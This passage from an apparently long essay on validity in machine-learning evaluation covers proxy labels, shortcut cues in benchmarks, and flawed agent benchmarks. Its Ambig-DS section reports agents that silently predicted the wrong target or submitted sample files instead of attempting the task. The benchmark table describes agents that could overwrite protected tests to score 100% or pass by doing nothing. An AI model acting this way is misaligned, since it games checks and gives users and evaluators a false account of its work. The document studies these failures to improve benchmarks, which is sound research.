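Changing the target variable can also be right, but then the claim has to change with it. With sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors would ideally like a warning 12 hours ahead. If the early signs are too faint, a reliable warning at six hours may do more good than an unreliable one at 12, and doctors can judge whether it would by considering what they could do in that time. But the two models' scores are not directly comparable, because a better score may mean only that the new task is easier. In an earlier version of their paper (2025),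 Guo, Gotz and Wang cite a comparison of four common ways to define sepsis prediction, in which the ratio of cases to non-cases ranged from 1:15 to 1:750.

Revising the task is harmful when a team switches to a new target because it is easier to predict but keeps the old name. To guard against this, the team can write down the seven decisions at the start, record each later change with its reason, and ask someone who hasn't seen the scores whether the new target would still serve the same decision.

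The failure criterion should allow for dropping the project, because sometimes no revision will fix the problem. One of the healthcare interviewees built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. The interviewee then realised that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had taken the test, while the model was meant for everyone who came in. The team found no way around this and dropped the project. The flaw was in decision 2, the population, and the accuracy figures did not reveal it.

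### Data-science agents and ambiguous tasks

Software agents built on language models now do much of this work, from reading a dataset to submitting predictions. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents notice when they haven't been told exactly what to predict. They took 51 tasks from an existing benchmark and made the target ambiguous. In one task, the target was the number of bicycles hired, stored in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value". They gave each decoy the same spread of values as the true target and tried to make it about equally easy to predict. In another 61 tasks, from a different benchmark, they left the target clear but removed the description of how predictions would be scored.

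Agents running on five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, built a model for the wrong target in 39% to 63% of tasks where the target was ambiguous. Guessing between two equally plausible columns would produce errors at about that rate, so the more telling result is that at most 4% of final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that would have let a user correct the choice. When the scoring rule was missing, 16% to 62% of runs ended in a valid submission for which the agent had either pursued some other objective or made no real attempt, for example by copying the sample file.

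The agents did much better when they could ask one short question of a helper that always answered truthfully. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong targets fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 43% to 2%. Knowing when to ask was harder. Prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask needless ones on clear tasks, often about style. When prompts discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked in 94% of the tasks with ambiguous targets and in none of the clear ones, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

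The researchers created these ambiguities on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. They also didn't examine the other decisions, including which features are available at prediction time. An agent that asked the right question about "val_1" and "val_2" could still have trained a pneumonia model on deaths that occurred under the treatment patients received, because that dataset has only one mortality column and it doesn't look ambiguous.

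## What goes wrong when the label only stands in for the outcome of interest?

The pneumonia records included the outcome of interest, death. Many datasets don't include theirs, so developers train on a proxy label, some other outcome that an institution happened to record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, use the example of stroke. A model can learn to predict which patients will have a stroke, but hospital records include only the strokes that doctors diagnosed. For each of these, the patient had to notice the symptoms and seek care, and a doctor had to suspect a stroke, order a scan and enter the diagnosis.

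If false diagnoses are rare, a model with features *x* therefore estimates a product:

$$P(\text{diagnosed} \mid x) \approx P(\text{stroke} \mid x)\times P(\text{diagnosed} \mid \text{stroke}, x)$$

The doctor wants to know a patient's risk of stroke, but the label records only diagnosed strokes. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk of stroke. If they had one, the patient who sees doctors often would be diagnosed 90% of the time, and the other 50%. A model that predicted the label perfectly would give them risks of 1.8% and 1.0%. Any sign that a patient uses health care often, such as a past cancer screening, could raise the prediction without having any effect on strokes.

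The features have the same weakness as the label, because heart disease appears in a patient's history only if somebody diagnosed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. If doctors often miss strokes in some group of patients, a model trained on their diagnoses will predict too few strokes in that group.

### Medical cost as a label for health need

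The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from American "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used commercial algorithm's inputs and scores, along with later outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

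The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

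A check against the label would have found little wrong, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost would have to understate Black patients' needs. Since everyone in the sample had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors.

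Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, state a general condition for this. If the true outcome *Y* causes the proxy *Y*′, as illness causes medical costs, the proxy is unbiased between groups *A* when

$$Y' \perp A \mid Y$$

People with the same true outcome should have the same distribution of the proxy, whatever their group. Cost fails this condition. Mhasawade and colleagues add that fitting a biased proxy better for each group, for instance by training separate models, can itself create unfairness on the true outcome.

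Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way, each on a different label, to find out how much the label mattered. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
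| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found costly and sick patients reasonably well, so a developer looking only at overall performance could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which aren't known in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

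Doctors, who could also enrol patients with lower scores, corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

Cost had some justification as the label, since one aim of the programmes is to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most. However, the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other spending, such as primary care. Recorded chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need because, like strokes, they are recorded only if diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so the true gap in health may have been larger than the measured one.

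The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same features and training procedure, the new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### A theorem about adding features

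Developers often assume that extra features can only help, since a model can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show exactly when this assumption fails. Suppose a simple model predicts the proxy *Y*′ from features *X*, and a complex model also uses *Z*. Each makes the best possible prediction of the proxy from its features:

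$$\hat Y_X = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X], \qquad \hat Y_{X,Z} = \mathbb{E}[Y' \mid X, Z]$$

The theorem compares their squared errors on the true outcome *Y*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big] = \Big(\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]\Big) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},\,Y\mid X)\big]$$

The left side is the change in error from adding *Z*, and a positive value means *Z* made predictions of the true outcome worse.

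The large bracket is the improvement that a developer sees when testing against the proxy, and it cannot be negative. Its first term is how much the proxy varies among people with the same *X*, and its second is how much the proxy varies among people with the same *X* and *Z*.

The simple model gives everyone with the same *X* the same prediction, whereas the complex model raises some of these predictions and lowers others. The covariance at the end is positive if the people whose predictions go up tend to have higher true outcomes. Adding *Z* helps only if twice this covariance, on average, is larger than the gain on the proxy.

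If the proxy is the true outcome, the average covariance equals the bracket, and the whole gain carries over. This also holds if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the features, which an earlier version of the paper (2023) proves separately. The usual advice to add information therefore still applies when labels contain only this kind of error, but it can fail when the error depends on the features, as it does when cost understates need more for some patients than for others.

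A small example makes the sizes clearer. Suppose that, given *X*, the new feature has variance 1, covariance 0.3 with the proxy and covariance −0.1 with the true outcome, and that the complex model is linear in *Z*. The model then adds 0.3 to its prediction for each unit of *Z*. Squared error on the proxy falls by 0.3² = 0.09. The covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome is 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03, so squared error on the true outcome changes by

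$$0.09 - 2(0.3)(-0.1) = 0.15$$

The developer sees an improvement of 0.09 while the predictions that matter get worse by 0.15.

Let *c* be the covariance of *Z* with the true outcome. Adding *Z* helps if 0.09 − 0.6*c* is below zero, which requires *c* > 0.15, or half the covariance with the proxy. The threshold is half because the ideal adjustment for the true outcome is *c* per unit of *Z*, but the model adjusts by 0.3. An adjustment in the right direction is better than none unless it is at least twice the ideal size.

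Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for the linear case, which is to leave out a feature if its covariances, given the other features, with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The rule is safe but misses some harmful features. With *c* = 0.1, both covariances are positive, yet including the feature raises error on the true outcome by 0.03.

### Arrests and neighbourhoods

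Opposite signs may sound unlikely for a proxy that anyone would seriously use, but they can arise quite naturally. American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. They want to know about future crime, but the training data record future arrests, which also depend on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with a person's behaviour *B* and arrests *A* in two periods, 0 and 1, and the level of policing *Z* in the person's neighbourhood:

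$$A_0 = \alpha Z + \gamma B_0 + \text{noise}, \qquad A_1 = \alpha Z + \gamma B_1 + \text{noise}$$

Here α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, and δ is how far the other causes of behaviour persist from one period to the next. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

Two people may have the same number of past arrests although only one lives in a heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour (β = 0), the person in that area probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer there to build up the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested. Given past arrests, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour is −αγδ, while its covariance with future arrests is positive.

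The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4. When β = 0, so that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, their equations imply that adding neighbourhood to past arrests cuts squared error on future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84. Squared error on future behaviour rises from 0.98 to 1.14, worse than the 1.00 from predicting the average for everyone. Given past arrests, neighbourhood's covariance with future behaviour turns positive once β passes about 0.09. But adding neighbourhood only starts to improve predictions of behaviour when β reaches about 0.38, where neighbourhood affects behaviour almost as strongly as it directly affects arrests.

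Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and their complex model added whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the complex model did better when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

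So the study shows what a court would have to believe about crime to justify using location, but not whether the court should use it. Research on drug arrests in Seattle and on speeding tickets supports the assumption that enforcement varies between places for the same behaviour, but doesn't establish how much offending varies among people with the same record.

Health data allow a more direct test, because they include a measure of need as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost from the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The complex model had 150 predictors, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple model had only the 128 predictors that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model selected more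 of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

This is good evidence that the effect can occur in realistic data with an ordinary proxy. But the released dataset protects privacy by using synthetic patients, whose variables approximate the statistical relationships in the real records, so the result needs repeating on real patients. The simple model also dropped past costs and demographics together, so the comparison can't show how much harm each did.

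### Other sources of bias in the label

Past decisions can also make a label misleading. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, identify five sources of what they call *target variable bias*, a systematic difference between the outcome that decision makers care about and its recorded substitute:

- *Outcome measurement error*: the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one of interest, as cost differs from need.
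- *Intervention effects*: past decisions changed the outcome, as intensive care did for the asthmatics with pneumonia (a case of Tal's target specification bias).
- *Selective labels*: the outcome is visible only after certain decisions. A court can observe whether people fail to appear for trial only if it released them.
- *Selection bias*: past decision makers treated some kinds of people differently, so those people are too rare or too common among the cases with known outcomes.
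- *Confounding*: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome, such as a test result that the doctor saw and the model did not.

Measurement error can affect any task. The other four problems arise only if the decision influences the outcome or whether anyone observes it, so they would not affect a model that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. Several of these problems can occur together. In the stroke example, untested patients have no reliable label, but the records usually show them as not having had a stroke, so the missing labels are harder to notice than empty cells would be.

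Research on how people use such models mostly leaves these problems out. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions people make with the help of algorithms. Of these, 66 were designed as if the proxy were the target, the person and the model had the same information, and decisions did not affect outcomes. Such experiments can show whether an algorithm's help makes people better at predicting the label, but not whether it improves their decisions.

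The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, can expose some of these problems before anyone trains a model. Researchers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. A perfect forecast of medical costs, for example, would still give low scores to sick patients who received little care.

### Remedies and their costs

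The most direct remedy is to collect the true outcome. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk about patients with possible heart attacks, Obermeyer and Mullainathan suggest asking how one would get the data if money were no object. Testing everyone for a blocked artery would show who has one, but it would be expensive and expose many healthy people to needless procedures. Using only the patients whom doctors chose to test is cheaper, but it brings back the problem of selective labels.

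Measuring the true outcome on a random subset of cases is a compromise, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that even a subset too small for training can show which features help. In the worked example, one would only need to know whether the covariance with the true outcome is above 0.15. If the true outcome also has variance 1, about 64 cases would put a covariance of −0.1 two standard errors below that threshold. It would take about 1,600 cases to do the same for a covariance of 0.1.

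If nobody can observe the true outcome, researchers can run a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the evaluation under many assumptions about how the outcome relates to the proxy, as in the arrest study. This requires little beyond computing time and expert knowledge, but it may not produce a clear recommendation. Guerdan and colleagues also warn that researchers often design simulated data to highlight the problem their method addresses, which can make the method look more dependable than it is.

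Changing the label worked well for the care programmes because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results. But the patients in the new model's highest-risk group accounted for only 12.1% of total spending, compared with 16.5% under the old label, which matters to a health system that mainly wants to save money. The new label also needs checking, for example by training on one proxy and testing on several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Agreement among proxies is weak evidence if they share a bias, though. Costs, diagnoses and hospital visits could all understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

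## How do test items, inputs and scoring rules come to test something else?

A benchmark can have correct labels for the right outcome and still measure something other than the intended task. Its items may contain a *shortcut*, a cue that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Its instructions may omit a requirement used in scoring. Its scoring rule may accept wrong results and reject right ones. Leaderboards don't show these faults, so researchers have to look for them with separate tests.

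### Cues that item writers leave behind

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is certainly true (labeled entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is certainly false (contradiction). In 2015 Samuel Bowman and colleagues published SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs. They used photo captions as premises and paid online workers to write one hypothesis per label for each caption.

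The task should require both sentences. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly. Always choosing the most common label would get 34.3% right. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, the classifier got about 53% right, compared with 35% for the most common label.

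The workers' writing habits seem to explain this. To contradict a caption quickly, they used words like "nobody", wrote that someone was sleeping, or mentioned a cat, since many of the photos showed dogs. To write a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose, which made it longer. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words from the caption. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because the example they gave was the one about the dogs.

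In Schlangen's terms, SNLI could pass verification, since its individual answers are correct, and still fail validation as a sample of the task. People who check items one at a time are unlikely to notice, because the pattern appears only across thousands of them. Quality control can also narrow a test. Discarding items on which labellers disagree makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases.

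Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard items may be harder for other reasons too. A score of 72.7% is still far above chance, so the models had learned more than these cues. Balancing each cue across the labels is a better solution than deleting the easy items. Removing every contradiction containing "no", for example, would make the word a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction.

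Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their model beat always guessing the most common label on six and did no better on the other four. The largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Software-generated datasets can contain cues too. On one that was generated from existing annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' datasets than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain similar cues.

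A model trained on only part of each item is called a *partial-input baseline*. High accuracy from such a model is good evidence that the dataset contains cues, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that it contains none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting a code word in every premise and another in every hypothesis, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A model given the whole item could score 100% by matching code words, while every partial-input baseline would stay at chance.

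Real data contain milder versions of this problem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra word let it solve 15% of the items it couldn't solve from the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". People in captions tend to smile at cameras, so the model could pick contradiction without any information about the boy.

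### BERT and argument comprehension

A partial-input baseline can show that a cue exists, but measuring how much of a model's score depends on that cue requires a different experiment. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, ran such an experiment on a test where a machine had come close to human performance. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible background assumptions, called warrants. One warrant connects the reason to the claim, and the other connects it to the opposite claim. For example, the reason "People can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

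BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 runs. People without training averaged 80%, and guessing would score 50%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the items need knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied.

They measured each possible cue word *k* in two ways. *Coverage* ξ is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two warrants. *Productivity* π is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. For "not", coverage was 0.64 and productivity 0.61. Someone who always picked the warrant with "not", and guessed when that was impossible, would be right this often:

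$$\xi\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi) = 0.64\times 0.61 + 0.5\times 0.36 \approx 0.57$$

On the test items alone the figure is only about 0.52, so this one word cannot explain BERT's score. Many weak cues together were far more useful. Given only the warrants, with no claim or reason, BERT still reached 71% in its best run.

Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each warrant was now correct in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone could not give away the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the doubled test and never exceeded 53%. Anyone who had followed the original argument should also get the copy right, so this is strong evidence that BERT's near-human score came from cues in the wording. The result covers one model trained on 1,210 items and doesn't show what later models can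 do.

### The "horse" test

Clever Hans was a German horse who, in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. His questioners leaned forward slightly when they asked a question and straightened up when he reached the right number, and Hans had learned to start and stop on those movements. He failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), the music researcher Bob Sturm defines a "horse" as a system that appears to perform a human feat but relies on irrelevant characteristics. One can test for a horse by changing something that shouldn't matter to the task and checking whether the score falls.

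*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) examines a neural network that sorted recordings into seven dance styles and got 190 of 206 test recordings right. The dataset was a convenience sample of 698 half-minute clips from a ballroom dancing website. Its makers wanted to test whether systems could recognise rhythmic patterns. But competition dances have official tempos, such as 120 to 128 beats per minute for the cha-cha and 174 to 180 for the Viennese waltz, and many of the clips had tempos close to these. A simple classifier that used only tempo, halved or doubled for some styles, did about as well as the network.

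Sturm took each recording that the network had classified correctly and slowed it down or sped it up in steps of 1%, without changing the pitch, until the answer changed. Tempo changes of no more than 6% reduced accuracy to chance. The network labelled most of the altered cha-chas, which were sped up by an average of 3.7 beats per minute, as "tango". Changing the pitch by as much as 16% made little difference. The network also gave confident answers to plain bursts of noise repeated at a steady rate.

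Sturm searched for the smallest tempo change that would alter each answer, so the fall to chance is a worst case. Changing the tempo of every recording by the same 5% would probably reduce accuracy less. But a cha-cha played slightly faster is still a cha-cha, and the network's answers depended on tempo far more than a dancer's would.

### Finding out whether a model uses the cue

Altered copies may be harder than the original items for reasons unrelated to the cue. Xu and Gao (2026) added a control for this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which examines benchmarks where a language model "judge" must identify the step in an AI agent's log that caused a failure. The judge should compare steps, for example by noticing that the agent declared a book ready to be placed after failing to find it in an earlier step.

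In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had created each failure by injecting an error at a chosen step. This left a trace in 310 of the logs, where the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the faulty step 99.7% of the time without using what the reasoning says, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%.

Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, which moved the stopping point but left the error in place. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, so neither had relied much on the stopping point as a cue. Small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels scored at least 99.7% before the change and lost between 31 and 99 points after it. A control classifier with no access to the stopping point lost 9 points, so the added text by itself explains only a small part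 of the larger drops. On the original leaderboard, the trained models would have looked 41 points better than GPT-4.1.

The mix of items also affects the scores. On a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that looked at one step at a time tied at 50.3%. The classifier did better on injected errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much worse on failures that agents had made naturally (20.0% to 54.5%). They tied only because two-thirds of the test failures were injected. Someone who wants to debug real agents would care more about the natural failures.

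Sometimes the cue comes from the labelling convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, replaying the logs confirmed a decisive wrong step in only 11.1% of failures. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so choosing the last step every time works very well. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position perform near chance.

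### When a cue is part of the task

A cue that works on the test may also be legitimate in the real task. Poliak and colleagues accept this for knowledge about the world. One of their datasets contains the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person could reject this without seeing the premise, and using such knowledge is arguably part of understanding language. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a more general word than "dog", so removing the easy items would also remove real inferences. Sturm says the usefulness of a "horse" depends entirely on what people need it for. Someone choosing music for a dance competition might be happy with a system that relies on tempo.

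Researchers don't always agree on which methods are acceptable. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology how clearly their field defines eight common tasks. For natural language inference, the answers ranged from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale. If the wording of a task's description is vague, people can reasonably disagree about whether a model has cheated.

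The reply seems right when a system has a definite use and the cue is as reliable there as in the test. Tempo may meet that condition at a dance competition, but it would not in a general music library. The word "nobody" in SNLI reflects how paid workers wrote contradictions in a hurry, and there is no reason to expect the same pattern in other texts, such as legal documents. Claims about human-like abilities need more than a reliable cue, because a system that used only wording would not comprehend arguments, even if wording predicted the right warrant everywhere.

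### Instructions that leave out what the scorer requires

Faulty instructions usually make a test too hard, unlike shortcuts, which make it too easy. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which introduces a set of research tasks for AI agents, describes an agent that correctly refused a request but scored zero because its wording didn't match the scorer's text pattern. Another agent scored zero for a correct diagnosis because it left out the section headings the scorer required. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant difficulty, since the test was meant to measure research ability.

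Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Tasks can also break after release. Some tasks in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, use live websites, and by 2025 changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section. This lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

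If another program has to read the output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure, but the instructions must state the format. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically, to prove that the task can be solved, and looking closely at surprising results. If good agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be broken. But a working solution doesn't prove that the instructions are clear, because the person who wrote it usually knew how answers would be scored. It would be better to have a capable person attempt the task with only the information that the agent gets.

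### Answers that pass without doing the task

These recommendations belong to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues drew up for tests in which an AI agent takes many steps to reach a result. It rests on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent has succeeded:

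$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{passing score}$$

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven of them and faults in outcome validity in seven.

| Benchmark | What the scorer checked | What could pass wrongly | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Whether the booking database ended in the right state | Doing nothing, when the request was impossible | 38% of tasks |
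| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Output on random numbers, always in the same shape and memory layout | Code that fails on other shapes or layouts | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Tests in a protected archive that the agent could overwrite | Replacing the tests with one that always passes | A possible score of 100% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | Whether a "sleep" command appeared in the database log | Including the command without getting it to run | Performance overstated by 32.5% |

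τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, because a good agent should recognise and refuse them. The correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty responses produces the same result without looking up any rules, and it scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. A do-nothing agent is a kind of partial-input baseline for agent benchmarks. It takes very little compute, and any benchmark on which it scores well above zero needs a closer look.

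The faults vary in what they imply about published scores. The SWE-Lancer result shows that an agent *could* score 100% by cheating, not that any had done so. The 38% means that a score in the thirties on those tasks was poor evidence that an agent could handle airline bookings, though it doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent had earned its score by doing nothing. The KernelBench figure bears more directly on published scores, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that had already passed.

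A benchmark's scoring rule can have a similar effect. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the judge has to name every faulty agent in a group. On one of its metrics, which gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent fell to 1.5% and GPT-4.1 to 20.7%.

### The CyberGym re-analysis

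CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known security flaws in open-source software. In its standard setting, the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and has to construct an input that crashes the program. The scorer runs this input on the flawed version and a repaired one, and passes it if only the flawed version crashes. This method is easy to run and looks objective, but the two versions may differ by several repairs, and the scorer doesn't check which flaw caused the crash.

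*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) re-analysed a run of all 1,507 tasks by GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI. One task concerned HarfBuzz, a program that lays out text. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but the agent's input crashed the code for a different font format. The input still passed because the repaired version of HarfBuzz happened to fix this other flaw too.

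Ding and Wu treated the flaw behind each task's reference crash report as the intended one. They checked whether the task's description, repair and program versions all matched that flaw, and separately judged whether the agent's input had triggered it. Under their stricter score, an input counts only if it passes under the original scoring rule and triggers the intended flaw.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Original pass rate | Pass rate requiring the intended flaw |
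|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and repair both point to another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description or only the repair is wrong | 23 | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

The first row shows why someone has to check the answers as well as the test items. Even where Ding and Wu found nothing wrong with the materials, 39 of the 1,052 passing inputs triggered some other flaw, and for four more there was too little evidence to tell.

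The fall to 34.5% on the mismatched tasks is harder to interpret. The agent never saw the crash report, only a description that pointed to a different flaw. It could do exactly what the description asked and still fail the stricter test, so the low figure reflects bad tasks more than a weak agent.

The original scorer also wrongly denied credit to twenty inputs that triggered the intended flaw, because they crashed the repaired version too. In one such task, the programmers had fixed one branch of an image-decoding routine but left the same mistake in the branch beside it. If every input that triggered the intended flaw counted as a success, the overall success rate would be 80.1%.

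These figures come from one run of one model. Ding and Wu accepted 782 inputs because their crash reports closely matched the reference, and a language model judged nearly all of the other 638 that gave usable reports. Nobody has independently validated either set, so the 78.8% has an unknown margin of error. The audit is somewhat better supported. A language model did most of it, but experts settled the cases where its two rounds disagreed, and a blind review of 90 other tasks changed only two labels.

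Ding and Wu suggest that CyberGym should state whether an input must trigger one specific flaw or any flaw that fits the description. A company checking whether it has fixed a reported flaw needs an input that triggers that flaw, so the HarfBuzz input would be useless to it, though a team looking for any way to crash the program would count that input as a success.

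## What did claims of human parity measure?

Even when a benchmark has sound items and a fair scoring rule, a claim that a machine matches people on it depends on a second measurement, the *human baseline*. Researchers must choose the people, decide how much of the task they see at once, find judges if there is no answer key, and pick a statistical test. Changing one of these choices can move the same system from level with people to behind them. Translation is the best-documented example, because the researchers who declared parity in 2018 released their data, and others then varied the choices one at a time.

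### Chinese to English news in 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft began with an intuitive definition, in which a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human one. They then redefined parity as having no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations of a test set. They added that parity in this sense doesn't mean the output is free of errors and doesn't automatically extend to other languages or kinds of text.

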